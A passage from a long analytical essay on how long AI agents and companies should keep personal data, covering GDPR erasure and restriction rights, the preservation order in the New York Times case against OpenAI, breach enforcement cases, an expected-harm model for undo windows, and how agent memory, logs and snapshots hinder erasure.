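One exception covers accounts associated with 89 web domains that the publishers listed, many of them apparently news sites. OpenAI agreed to keep preserving those accounts' logs wherever they originate. The list includes Spanish and British domains, so some European data may well remain.

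The stipulation doesn't explain why it treats European data differently. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan attribute the exclusion to privacy compliance. Their reading is plausible, but the court didn't rule that European law required the exclusion.

In an update of 22 October 2025, OpenAI said that it still held limited user data from April to September of that year and had not given it to the publishers. The order dates only from May, so the April data may be chats that were still in their 30-day deletion period when the order arrived.

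The publishers did obtain other conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A company that keeps data may have to show it to opponents in a lawsuit, even if the people who wrote it have nothing to do with the dispute.

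The parties still disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the preservation order. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company kept deleting logs after 13 May 2025 and had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample of 20 million because the originals no longer existed. OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a selective timeline with entries up to 30 October, lists no decision on the motion. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the wider case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November.

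If the allegation is true, OpenAI's automatic deletion continued despite an explicit court order. The kitchen company could make the same mistake if the owner told the agent about a legal hold but left the mail system's automatic purge running.

### A foreign court order under the GDPR

It is unclear whether OpenAI could have relied on Wang's order to refuse a European user's request for erasure. In its public answer to a question about the GDPR, OpenAI said that it had to follow the law and was challenging the order, but it didn't explain which exception would apply.

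The exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so it does not cover an order from a New York court. It could cover a German court's order to preserve the kitchen company's emails, because that order would have force under German law.

The exception for establishing, exercising or defending legal claims is more promising. Its wording doesn't limit the claims to European courts, and both the publishers' claims and OpenAI's defense depend on the logs. But the exception applies only as far as keeping the data is necessary. It could reasonably cover a chat in which a user extracted a Times article. It is much harder to justify keeping every deleted conversation, including those about a rash or a divorce, on the grounds that a few users might be hiding something. Wang's order doesn't supply the proportionality assessment this would need, because she expressly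 left that question open on 16 May.

OpenAI would also need a legal basis for holding the data, separate from any exception to erasure. The GDPR's basis for legal obligations is also limited to obligations under EU or member state law. The company would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against its users' interests. Keeping the chats in a locked system would help its case, but the billions of irrelevant chats among them would weaken it.

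Article 48 covers foreign judgments that order the transfer or disclosure of personal data. Such orders are enforceable only if they rest on an international agreement, though a controller may have other lawful grounds for a transfer. The article would cover an order to hand data to American lawyers, but it doesn't clearly cover an order to leave the same data where it is.

A narrow hold on identified accounts could therefore comply with the GDPR, while a hold on all deleted chats probably could not. The October 2025 stipulation brought the hold close to the narrow version, but the New York court never had to decide whether the GDPR required the change.

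### Restriction of processing

The right to restriction under Article 18 applies in four situations:

1. The person disputes the accuracy of the data, and the controller needs time to check it.
2. The processing is unlawful, but the person prefers restriction to erasure.
3. The controller no longer needs the data, but the person needs it for a legal claim.
4. The person has objected to the processing, and the controller has yet to establish whether its own reasons outweigh the objection.

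The controller may store the data while the restriction lasts. It may use the data in other ways only with the person's consent, for a legal claim, to protect someone else's rights, or for reasons of important public interest. The controller must tell the person before it lifts the restriction.

The third situation gives a never-delete rule unusually strong support, because the person the data is about wants the company to keep it. Suppose the kitchen customer is suing the manufacturer of her leaking sink, and the company's photographs show how the fitters installed it. The company no longer needs the photographs and would normally delete them. If she asks for restriction instead, an agent that deleted them would harm the person data protection law is meant to protect.

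Article 18 doesn't let a company keep data by labelling it "restricted" if the customer has a valid right to erasure and wants the data deleted. Restriction is still useful when another duty requires the company to keep a record. OpenAI's separate system worked in much the same way, though it resulted from a court order rather than a request under Article 18.

A never-delete rule can't replace restriction, because it would protect the two invoices from deletion without stopping the agent from using the customer's address in other work.

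### How long each duty lasts

Tax law and the anti-money-laundering directive set periods for keeping data, so a company can easily tell when those duties end. Article 32 of the GDPR sets no period, and a legal hold may last until a court lifts it. A supporter of never-delete rules could argue that a company can't schedule deletion when it doesn't know how long a duty will last.

Article 32 protects data that the company has some other reason to hold. It requires the company to be able to restore its current customers' records if an agent destroys them. It doesn't require the company to be able to restore records it should have erased, because then the company could use Article 32 to justify keeping every record, and storage limitation would have no effect.

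It is harder to set an end date for a hold, because nobody knows on the first day when the case will finish. But each hold is tied to a specific dispute, so somebody can check whether that dispute is still going on. Wang's order had no end date either, and the parties ended its continuing duty within five months. A hold can outlast its case if nobody reviews it, so the company needs to record which case each hold belongs to and who will lift it.

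If several duties cover the same record, the company keeps it until the last of them ends. A duty that covers one record doesn't extend to the record next to it. For the German kitchen company, with all the correspondence dating from 2025, the result would look like this:

| Record | Reason to keep it | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Two invoices | Tax law | 31 December 2033 |
| Emails that agreed or changed the order | Rules on commercial letters | 31 December 2031 |
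| Emails and photographs about the leaking sink | Legal claim | The claim is over |
| Emails about parking | None | Erase without undue delay |

The law supports a strict limit on what the agent may destroy on its own. But a rule that kept all four kinds of record forever would go beyond every duty in the table, and it would have no legal basis for keeping the parking emails at all.

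## The harm caused by data kept too long

The kitchen company has no legal reason to keep the emails about parking. Keeping them may still look harmless, because the owner can delete them next year as easily as today. Never-delete rules rely on the assumption that delaying deletion does no harm.

The assumption holds for the company's own copies but fails once somebody else has a copy. If an intruder downloads the mailbox in October, the owner can delete every message in November and the intruder will still have them all.

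### A leak is irreversible too

A leak doesn't meet Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for undo. A saved copy doesn't help, because the company still has its data but has lost control over who else can read it.

People can limit some of the damage by changing a password, which takes a minute, or replacing a bank card, which takes a few days. But they can't change their date of birth or a past diagnosis, and the floor plan of a house stays accurate until someone alters the layout.

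Some companies have paid attackers to delete stolen data. Blackbaud, a US company, makes software that charities, schools and hospitals use to keep records on donors and patients. In 2020 it paid an attacker 24 Bitcoin, then worth $235,000, for a promise to delete the data stolen from it. Blackbaud could not confirm the deletion, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Blackbaud Complaint*. Latitude, an Australian lender, refused to pay after an attack in March 2023 because payment would not guarantee that the thieves destroyed the data.

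Deleting wrongly kept data later works only if nobody has already copied it. Someone also has to go back and delete it, and companies often don't.

### Three breaches involving old data

In each of the following cases, an organisation kept personal data after it had served its purpose, and outsiders got into the organisation's records. None of the cases involved an AI agent.

An attacker entered Blackbaud's systems on 7 February 2020 with a customer's login and password, and stayed undetected until 20 May. By then the attacker had taken the personal information of millions of people, including Social Security numbers, bank details and reasons for medical visits. The FTC alleged that Blackbaud had retention policies but didn't enforce them, and so kept data "for years longer than was necessary". Some of it came from former customers and some from organisations that never became customers.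 The backup files contained complete, unencrypted records, even for former customers.

The FTC charged Blackbaud's retention of data separately from its poor security. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that this was the FTC's first standalone unfairness claim over a failure to implement and enforce reasonable retention practices. In May 2024 the FTC (2024) finalised an order that requires Blackbaud to delete data it no longer needs and to adopt a retention schedule. Lalsinghani notes that the order carried no financial penalty. Blackbaud did pay $49.5 million to a group of states, according to JD Supra's *Blackbaud Settles Multistate Investigation Related to Data Breach for $49.5 Million*, and settled separately with California for $6.75 million, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6.75 Million Settlement Against Blackbaud* (2024). Both settlements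 mainly concerned Blackbaud's security and its handling of the breach, so they don't show how much it paid for keeping data too long. This case is the weakest proof of the three because Blackbaud settled the FTC's charges before any court had tested them.

The French case includes a formal finding. In autumn 2024, an attacker broke into two sister telecom companies, Free Mobile and Free, through their staff's remote-work connection. According to SC Media, the attacker accessed 19,460,891 Free Mobile contracts and 5,172,577 Free contracts, some of which included bank account numbers. The number of people affected is probably lower, since one person can hold several contracts.

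CNIL's *Data breach* (2026) reports that the regulator fined Free Mobile €27 million and Free €15 million. CNIL found excessive retention only at Free Mobile, which had kept millions of pieces of subscribers' data without justification. The company had never finished introducing its system for purging old data, according to Delsol Avocats' *CNIL Sanctions Free Mobile And Free For Various Breaches Of The GDPR* (2026). Inspectors found data on more than 15 million contracts that had ended over five years earlier, three million of them over ten years earlier. Free Mobile has since begun sorting these records to keep, for ten years, only the data its accounts require, and CNIL gave it six months to finish.

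CNIL didn't state in its announcement how many of the old contracts the attacker reached. The €27 million fine also covers weak security and an inadequate notice to subscribers, so it is impossible to tell how much the retention added to it.

In late 2023 the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service, reported that intruders had entered two disused psychiatric hospitals where it stored paper records. The intruders had posted videos that showed medical files. In April 2024 the HSE learned from social media that people had also entered a basement at one of the sites. The basement held what the HSE called "old mental health" records.

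Inspectors then visited 12 sites and found files rotting, covered in animal droppings or stored in a shipping container in a turf shed. The Data Protection Commission (2026) decided that the HSE had infringed both the storage limitation principle and its security duties, and fined it €645,000 in total. It also ordered the HSE to destroy records it no longer needs. The commission's announcement does not give the number of people affected or the exact age of the files.

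Blackbaud had a retention policy and Free Mobile had a half-finished purge, so both companies had at least planned to delete old data. They could have deleted it for years, but they didn't. A never-delete rule without a purge process relies on the same intention to delete data later.

Allens' *2025 regulatory enforcement trends and what they mean for the year ahead* reports that APRA, which supervises Australia's pension funds, told them that keeping sensitive data for long periods increases the consequences of a security incident. The cases also support this claim, but they don't show that old data makes a break-in more likely. None of the three regulators measured how much harm came from the old records rather than the current ones.

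### Who bears each mistake

When an agent deleted William Baude's lecture notes, the loss was his own. Someone in his position can choose the tool, limit what it may open and keep a backup. People who write never-delete rules are usually in the same position, protecting their own work.

A leak mostly harms the people in the records, who had no part in writing the rule. Somebody who gave $50 to a charity may never have heard of Blackbaud. The Latitude breach exposed records of around 14 million customers going back to 2005, according to CHOICE, an Australian consumer organisation. Some of them had been customers of GE Money, whose records Latitude acquired when it took over that business in 2015, and they were unlikely to ask Latitude to delete data they didn't know it had.

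The people whose data leaks may also be the last to find out. The FTC alleged that Blackbaud took two months to notify its customers and then told them they didn't need to do anything. CNIL found that the email from Free and Free Mobile left out information people needed to protect themselves. The Irish commission found that the HSE had failed to tell the people affected. Someone whose ten-year-old contract has leaked may first hear of it from a debt collector, whereas a business owner whose customer database disappears will know by the next working day.

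This is probably why, to the person who sets up the agent, keeping data seems to have almost no downside. The owner gets the whole benefit of a long undo window but bears only part of the risk, so an owner who considers only the company's own losses will choose a window that is too long.

But mistaken deletions can hurt data subjects too, from PocketOS's car renters to patients whose clinic loses their allergy records. The Irish commission itself listed the risk that records would be unavailable for medical care. These risks are a good reason to protect records that someone still relies on, and to give them a longer undo window than a folder of old quotes.

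The HSE's handling of its files is a poor argument for keeping everything. It kept files for too long and still let mould destroy some of them, and others were so disordered that staff could not have found a particular patient's record. A man who asked a kitchen company for a quote in 2022 gains nothing from the company keeping his floor plan.

### How much security helps

Another reply is that a company should protect its old data better rather than delete it. Encryption and access limits reduce the risk of exposure. If Blackbaud had encrypted its backups and stored the keys elsewhere, a stolen backup would have been useless to the thief.

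Encryption does little against an intruder who logs in as an authorised user, because the system decrypts the data for anyone with the right password. The Blackbaud attacker started with a customer's password. Limiting access helps more, so a soft-deleted folder that only one administrator can restore is safer than one in a trash folder that every employee and the agent can open.

Even good security sometimes fails. Attackers obtained Qantas customers' data by deceiving someone over the phone, yet Australia's privacy regulator found no failings in how the airline had protected personal information, according to iTnews' *Qantas escapes formal OAIC probe over 2025 vishing breach*. CNIL acknowledged in the Free decisions that no company can eliminate every risk. Security lowers the chance of a leak in any given month, but the total chance grows for as long as the data exists. Once a company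 has erased every copy, the data can no longer leak from its systems.

### An expected-harm comparison

How long should an undo window last if both mistaken deletions and leaks are irreversible? A small calculation can show what the answer depends on. Suppose the agent moves one customer's folder to the trash. All the inputs are invented:

- As in the earlier example of an old folder, there is a 2% chance that the deletion was a mistake and a loss of €10,000 if it was, which makes an expected loss of €200.
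- Of the mistakes nobody has noticed yet, half come to light every ten days.
- In each month that the folder exists, there is a 0.1% chance that it leaks.
- A leak also does €10,000 of harm, so the calculation doesn't assume that either kind of mistake is worse.

Each month of undo divides the €200 by eight and adds about €10 of expected harm from leaks. For a window of *w* months:

expected cost = 200 × 2^(−3*w*) + 10*w*

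| Undo window | Unnoticed mistakes | Leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €200 | €0 | €200 |
| 1 month | €25 | €10 | €35 |
| 2 months | €3 | €20 | €23 |
| 3 months | Under €1 | €30 | €30 |
| 1 year | Almost €0 | €120 | €120 |
| 2 years | Almost €0 | €240 | €240 |

The total is lowest at about 54 days. Being able to undo a deletion is extremely valuable in the first few weeks, which supports the argument for having agents use the trash. By the third month, almost everyone who would notice a mistake has already noticed it, but the trash folder is still exposed.

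An undo window of more than 20 months is worse than no undo at all, however quickly people notice mistakes. Even a perfect undo can save at most the €200 that a mistaken deletion would cost on average, and the expected harm from leaks reaches that amount after 20 months. An unlimited window could be better than no undo only if the expected monthly harm from leaks fell towards zero.

With other inputs, the best window is

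*w** = *T* × log₂(0.69 × *pL* / (*qDT*))

where *p* is the chance of a mistake, *L* the loss it causes, *q* the monthly chance of a leak, *D* the damage a leak does, and *T* the number of months in which half of the unnoticed mistakes come to light. A negative result means that the company should purge immediately.

Doubling the loss from a mistaken deletion lengthens the best window by only ten days, because most mistakes are discovered early. Even if encryption and access limits cut the chance of a leak by 90%, the best window grows only from 54 days to 87.

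Slow discovery matters more. If half of the unnoticed mistakes take three months to surface, as they might with family photographs, the best undo window is between six and seven months. If they take a year, the best window drops to about two and a half months, and even then the benefit of undo barely exceeds the harm of keeping the data, because each extra month catches so few mistakes. In that situation someone should look through the trash instead of waiting for a mistake to surface.

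For a clinic, by contrast, with a loss of €1 million, leak damage of €100,000 and a year for half the mistakes to surface, the best window is about three and a half years. The window can also be longer for data that goes stale, such as an old delivery address, because a leak does less damage as time passes, but a psychiatric diagnosis doesn't go stale in the same way.

The best window is shorter if the customer herself has asked for erasure, because the deletion is then much less likely to be a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is 0.2% instead of 2%, the best window is 21 days, so a one-month erasure deadline burdens the company less than the 54-day figure suggests. Giving extra weight to harm that falls on people who had no say also shortens the window. Backups would increase the exposure in every row of the table.

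The least certain input is the monthly chance of a leak. Australia's privacy regulator, OAIC (2026), reports that data breaches are still increasing. Sanjose (2026) reports in *Mega breaches nearly triple as health sector tops Australia’s data breach count* that the number affecting more than a million people rose from four to eleven. These counts can't give the chance of a leak at a kitchen company, because they leave out organisations that had no breach.

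The averages also leave out that an intruder who gets into the file store will probably take every folder at once. For a company with 5,000 old folders, the same inputs give a 0.1% chance each month of €50 million in harm, more than a small business could ever pay in compensation.

### Where no law requires erasure

The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activities, or data about people who have died. Suppose the kitchen company's owner uses a second agent, also with a never-delete rule, for private mail. Years ago a friend wrote the owner several long messages about her divorce, and now she asks the owner to delete them. The GDPR doesn't require the owner to agree.

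There is still a good moral reason to delete old messages. The FTC had no specific law on retention periods to apply to Blackbaud, so it used a general test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Most people would accept a similar principle in private life, that it is wrong to expose others to a serious risk they can't control for the sake of a small convenience. The friend can't secure the owner's mailbox, and the owner probably hasn't opened those messages in years.

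She would have some reason to ask for erasure even if the mailbox could never leak. She was confiding in one person, who would probably forget most of the details. She didn't agree to a permanent record that software can search in a second and quote in an unrelated reply. Erasure gives her back some control over who knows about that part of her life.

The owner has a claim too, because the messages are also part of the owner's past. People keep letters for decades, and families are often grateful that they did. The owner should refuse some deletion requests. If the friend had sent threats, for example, the owner would have good reason to keep them as evidence. But the reason for refusing should concern these particular messages. The chance that something in them might be useful one day is too weak a reason, because it applies equally to every message anyone has received.

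Most people never ask for their data to be deleted, often because they have forgotten it exists. The organisation can ask them instead. After a breach at the health portal Manage My Health, New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner said that organisations with customer accounts should generally contact an account holder after 12 months of inactivity to ask whether they want to keep the account (*Final report into Manage My Health inquiry a wake-up call for agencies*, 2026). They should also have a clear process for the representatives of someone who has died. The guidance is for organisations, but a private person could follow it too, and an agent could easily send the messages.

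The Privacy Commissioner adds that people who never finish registering have not authorised an organisation to keep collecting and storing information in their account. The man who wanted a quote in 2022 is in much the same position.

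## Copies an agent makes while it works

Even if the kitchen company emptied its trash, shortened its undo windows and waited for its backups to expire, it would still hold some of the customer's data, because its agent has made other copies. An erasure procedure written for a mailbox, a contact database and a file store doesn't cover them.

### One email in seven places

Suppose that in May, when the company was planning her kitchen, the customer wrote that the fitters shouldn't come on Tuesday or Thursday mornings because she has dialysis then. The agent read the email, moved two appointments and replied. The email was one of the sixty that went into the trash on 1 March, but by then other copies of its contents existed.

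To answer her, the agent's software put together a working context, the text a language model receives for its next step. It included the owner's instructions, the recent messages and her full email. A language model on its own keeps no information from one task to the next, so developers add a long-term memory. The agent saved a note there saying not to visit on Tuesday or Thursday mornings because the customer has dialysis. On Friday it read the week's notes and wrote a summary of all open jobs, which mentions her treatment in half a sentence between details of two other customers' worktops.

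The memory software also computed an embedding of each note, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, so a search for "medical appointments" can find the dialysis note even though the words differ. Nobody can read her name in the numbers, but *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) points out that software can largely recover a text from its embedding.

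Three more copies came from features that make the agent safer or easier to repair. Tool-call logs record each command the agent sends and the result, so when the agent opened the email, the log kept its full text. A checkpoint saves an unfinished task, usually including the working context, so that the agent can resume it after a crash or a wait for approval. The agent also saved an undo snapshot of the customer's record, including the notes, before it moved the appointments.

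How long these copies last depends on what the owner and the suppliers have configured, so the table gives what usually ends each one.

| Copy | Can someone search it by person? | What ends it | What removing her data takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working context | Yes, while the task is open | The end of the task, unless the software saves the transcript | Closing the task |
| Long-term memory | Only if each note carries her name or customer number | Usually a deletion, since many notes have no expiry date | Deleting the note and whatever the agent derived from it |
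| Summary | Only if it names her | The next rewrite, which may copy the old text | Rewriting it without her |
| Search index of embeddings | Only through a link from each embedding to its note | A rebuild of the index | Deleting the embedding and clearing the index file |
| Tool-call logs | By text search, which misses messages that don't name her | A retention setting, if there is one | Cutting out the entries or waiting for them to expire |
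| Checkpoint | Rarely, because its label is a task number | The end of the task or a later cleanup | Deleting it, after which the task can't resume |
| Undo snapshot | Rarely, because its label is a date or version | The end of the undo window, if there is one | Editing or deleting every snapshot that contains her |

On 1 March the agent searched the mail, the contacts and the files, so it looked in none of these places. There may also be copies outside the company. The firm that supplies the language model may log every request it receives, and the nightly backup probably copies everything on the company's disks.

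### What a forget request removes

Memory software usually has a delete function, but using it may not remove every copy. Ameur and colleagues tested mem0, an open-source memory tool, with six messages, two of which contained secrets such as a door code. The tool wrote 11 memories. The researchers searched for memories on each secret subject and deleted all three matches. No live memory mentioned a secret after that, but all three secrets were still on the disk. The history database in mem0 keeps the text of deleted memories by design, and the file behind the search index still contained them too.

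Such a history helps an owner whose agent has deleted the wrong memory. For the kitchen customer, it means deleting the dialysis note writes a new copy of it into another file.

Summaries cause a different problem because they remain after the original is deleted. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, hid random codes in 50 chat histories, had the software summarise each history as key facts, and then deleted only the original passages. They could still extract the code from the summary in about 20% of cases, the same share as when they deleted nothing. In the rest, the summary had already left the code out. Rewriting the summary, deleting it, or blanking out the code each reduced the figure to zero. A random code is easy to find, but somebody erasing the customer's data also has to recognise indirect references such as "the lady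 with the Tuesday treatment".

Many people will tell the agent to forget something. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on 135 such requests, spread across 50 invented conversations. Each conversation also had a version without the requests, so that a system earned no credit for forgetting a fact it had never stored. A system passed on a request only if it stopped revealing the information even when asked trick questions, kept its unrelated memories, and could still learn similar facts. No system passed on more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%).

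The test is strict, since one wrong answer fails the whole request. One system failed because it had no way to delete anything and stored the request like any other message, so "please forget that I have dialysis" would have added another record of the user's dialysis. Another deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a street address. An owner who relies on such a system needs time to undo its deletions.

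To measure what complete erasure requires, Ameur and colleagues also planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations and let a language model write the memory. They assumed an attacker who steals every file and the current encryption keys. After an ordinary deletion, the attacker could recover 70 of the secrets. Giving each item its own key and destroying the forgotten message's key still left 67 recoverable, because the model had copied the information into notes and summaries encrypted with other keys.

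The paper's own method, Linera, computes each note's key from the keys of everything the model had in view when it wrote the note. Once the company destroys the key to one email, every note and summary written with that email in view becomes unreadable, even in old backups. The attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. The method can't erase a fact that a second email repeats, or that someone copied out of the system before the erasure request.

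It also destroys notes that had nothing to do with the secret. If a note was written with *f* messages in view, and the company forgets a random share *p* of all messages, then

chance that the note survives ≈ (1 − *p*)^*f*

When the company forgets 1% of its messages, a note based on four of them survives 96% of the time, but one based on a hundred survives only 37%. In the experiment, forgetting 1% erased 73% of the derived memories if the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but only 3.8% if it took notes on four messages at a time. The model could rewrite the lost summaries from the surviving messages, and its answers were then about as good as before. The models were small, and a larger one may copy secrets more or less often, but the arithmetic would be the same.

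The Friday summary is therefore a poor design for a company that expects erasure requests. It covers every open job, so erasing one customer means rewriting text about all the others.

Some traces contain no readable data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term behavioural residue for stored information that still influences an agent's decisions after a deletion. If the agent had turned the dialysis note into a scheduling rule for the customer's address, the rule would still apply after the note was deleted. Removing personal data from a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is a different problem from deleting stored records.

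### ChronoMem and the snapshots it keeps

An agent's memory can also need a way to undo changes, because the agent may record something false or a stranger may plant a false note in it. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) builds one on top of Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source framework for writing agents. Each time the agent writes to its memory, ChronoMem adds an entry to a log that only grows, saves a snapshot of the whole memory, and stores a short description of what changed.

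To go back, the owner types something like "undo the update about the delivery dates". ChronoMem searches the descriptions twice, once by keyword and once by embedding, and merges the two rankings:

score = 1/(*k* + keyword rank) + 1/(*k* + embedding rank)

The constant *k*, commonly 60, keeps a single first-place ranking from deciding the result. Another model then reorders the best candidates. ChronoMem loads the winning snapshot as the active memory and removes later versions. From then on, the agent reads only the restored memory.

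Su and colleagues tested this on two collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. The agent read everything, received a request to go back, and then had to answer questions as if the later part had never happened. On LoCoMo, ChronoMem chose exactly the right version 20.5% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the merged search without the final reordering. On MemoryAgentBench, the paper reports ChronoMem's result as 33.4% in its table and 39.4% in its text.

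Answers after a rollback improved more clearly. On LoCoMo, their overlap with the correct answers was 31% to 39%, depending on the model, compared with 19% to 29% when the agent only retrieved relevant passages and below 3% when the researchers left the memory alone and told the model to roll back. All three models were small, and a stronger one might follow that instruction better, but telling an agent to ignore a customer's data is no substitute for removing it.

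An owner should check the chosen version before restoring it. ChronoMem picked the wrong version in about four out of five LoCoMo cases, and a rollback that goes too far also removes good versions.

Su and colleagues don't discuss how to erase one person from past snapshots. Their design makes it laborious. Deleting the dialysis note is itself a change to the memory, so it would produce a new snapshot without the note and leave the note in all the old ones. If the agent writes to its memory 20 times a day, about 6,000 snapshots from the ten months since May contain it. To remove the customer from all of them, the company would have to:

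1. open every snapshot since the first note about her, because the search covers only the descriptions of changes;
2. delete her notes from each one, and rewrite each summary that mentions her;
3. edit the log, although its entries are supposed never to change, because someone could rebuild the old memory from it;
4. remove her from the descriptions and their embeddings, including the description of the deletion;
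5. clear what remains in the database file and its backups.

ChronoMem keeps a separate history for each user, but that doesn't help here because the user is the company's owner, and the customer is only someone the notes are about.

As a shortcut, the company could roll the memory back to April. That would remove the later snapshots, but the agent would lose ten months of notes about everybody else, and the log would still contain the notes about her. The company could instead delete every old snapshot and keep only the clean new one. This is quick and thorough if the company also deals with the log and the descriptions, but nobody could undo any earlier mistake in the memory.

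An erasure list is less drastic. The company would apply it after each rollback, as it would after restoring a backup, so that the agent never used her data again. But the old snapshots would still contain the data, and ChronoMem's design gives them no expiry date.

### How much research covers undo and deletion

ChronoMem is unusual in offering an undo. The *Always-On Agents* survey, from June 2026, sorted 435 works by the operations they deal with, and one work can count under several.

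| Operation | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 | 62% |
| Writing it | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back | 27 | 6% |

These figures estimate where research has concentrated and do not cover the whole field. The survey deliberately searched for work on deletion, rollback and permissions, so the figures in the lower rows are more likely to be too high than too low. None of the 435 works reported how often a system recovered from a corrupted memory, or what resources that took.

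The count of 66 works on forgetting also overstates how much research there is on erasure. The usual approach is decay, which gives a memory less weight the longer nobody uses it. That keeps old facts from crowding out new ones, but the record stays in the store and the right query can still retrieve it. The 27 works on rollback also cover different problems. Some restore a stored fact, some reverse a half-finished task, and fewer still deal with effects outside the system, such as a payment.

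The survey, however, describes memory designs that record everything in a permanent signed ledger so that an auditor can trust the history. The permanence that stops anyone from quietly altering the ledger also stops them from removing a customer's data.

Commercial products let people delete some of what an assistant remembers. According to the survey, ChatGPT users can view and delete saved memories, but they have to delete chats, files and data in connected apps separately. An owner who deletes the conversation about the customer's appointments may therefore leave behind a saved memory about her.

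### Spain's guidance on memory and logs

The Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, covers these copies in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, guidance it issued in February 2026. The guidance distinguishes the memory an agent works with from the logs of what it did, and treats both as places where people's data accumulates and their GDPR rights apply. Using an agent should not weaken those rights, so an organisation has to plan for access, correction, erasure and restriction when it designs the memory.

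To erase the data, somebody has to be able to find it. The AEPD recommends a catalogued memory that staff can search by content, erase from and restrict, with a record of who has had access. A folder of unlabelled notes would not meet this standard. If each of the kitchen company's notes carried a customer number, the owner could find the dialysis note without guessing how the agent had phrased it.

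The guidance also recommends considering separate memories for separate purposes, for individual cases within a purpose, and for individual users. Designs can range from a single store, where the agent chooses what to use, to a separate compartment for each case and each user. The regulator leaves the degree of separation to the organisation and accepts that some memory, such as company policies, can serve every task.

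One of its examples is similar to the kitchen company's case. An agent that handles complaints may store old cases to help it deal with later ones better. The organisation should ask whether the agent needs the earlier customers' personal data for that. Usually, "some customers can't have visits on certain mornings" would be just as useful as the dialysis note. If the memory is shared, one customer could also draw out information about another by asking the agent carefully chosen questions.

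Logs are harder to separate, because several tasks may use the same component. If the company's agent answers customers, sorts job applications and plans deliveries with one language model, that model's log mixes data about customers, applicants and drivers. The AEPD suggests that the shared component record only where a request came from and what type it was. The full text would go into a separate log for each purpose, where the company can control it.

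The guidance calls for strict retention periods and a procedure for deleting data when those periods end. The periods should depend on the category of data and what each component needs. The guidance also suggests letting unused memories expire automatically and allowing people to switch off long-term memory for tasks that don't need it. Organisations may choose among these measures, but the underlying duties, such as storage limitation, are binding. If an agent counts as high-risk, the company would have to keep its logs for at least the AI Act's minimum period.

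The AEPD also wants organisations to be able to trace where data came from, who used it and where it went, which creates some tension in its advice. A log detailed enough to show that the agent copied the dialysis email into a summary may contain the email. The company can avoid most of this problem by logging references instead of text. For example, the log could record that message 1182 went into note 304, and that note 304 went into the summary of 16 May. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes a similar record for conversations with language models, so that deleting one message also removes later messages derived from it. The company's references don't reveal the customer's illness, but they still relate to her while the company can link them to her, so they need an expiry date too.

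Separating customers' data would also make a system like ChronoMem easier to reconcile with erasure. If the company kept one memory and one history of snapshots per customer, it could erase the customer's dialysis note by deleting her whole history, and the other customers' undo snapshots would remain. But a single rollback could no longer restore the entire memory to one consistent moment, which is what Su and colleagues set out to provide. The company would also have to stop the agent from writing summaries that mix customers' data, or rewrite those summaries after each erasure.

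## How to give undo an end date

The kitchen company can offer undo first and erase the data afterwards, as long as the undo window closes and the backups expire before the erasure deadline. Someone has to choose when the undo window ends, and the company's systems have to enforce that date automatically, even when the owner is on holiday.

Suppose the owner has changed the settings before the customer writes on 1 March. The agent finds her records the same day, and the owner takes until 4 March to pick out the ones the company must legally keep. The agent then hides the rest. The owner can restore them for seven days, and each nightly backup is kept for 30 days.

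### Timed soft deletion

An ordinary trash folder hides data and eventually empties itself, but anyone with access to the account can open it in the meantime. A stricter version adds a lock and a check:

1. On 4 March the software removes the customer's records from every screen, search and folder that the staff and the agent use.
2. It moves them to a quarantine, a separate store that only one administrator can open. The agent can put records in but can't read them or take them out.
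3. It gives each record a purge date, 11 March, and sends the owner a list of what it has moved.
4. On 11 March a scheduled program deletes every record with that date, unless the administrator has restored it.
5. The program checks the storage itself for anything left over and reports the result to the owner.

When a retention period ends, one organisation in the EDPB's survey on erasure uses a tool to collect everything it holds about the person from all its systems and move it to a separate system that employees can't open. The organisation permanently erases the data one month later. The EDPB calls this an interesting solution and lists it among its best practices. It doesn't report how often anyone had to restore data, so it gives no evidence that a month is the right length.

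That month starts when a retention period runs out, when no customer is waiting for an answer. If the kitchen company also allowed a month for an erasure request, a quarantine that began on 4 March would last until 4 April, three days after the company's answer was due.

The purge may also stop running, as programs often do after a software update or an expired password. Nobody complains, because nothing visible goes wrong. The EDPB recommends that controllers verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it, and some use software that automatically creates a record as proof. Others test their staff with fake requests. The owner could test the software in the same way by adding an invented customer with an unusual surname, requesting her erasure, and searching the storage for that surname after the purge date.

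A countdown can also restart. If an agent restores a file to look at it and then deletes it again, an ordinary trash folder will usually treat this as a new deletion and start another full undo window. An agent that did this every week would keep the file forever without breaking any rule. A fixed calendar date prevents this, provided the software keeps the original date when a record leaves the quarantine and returns.

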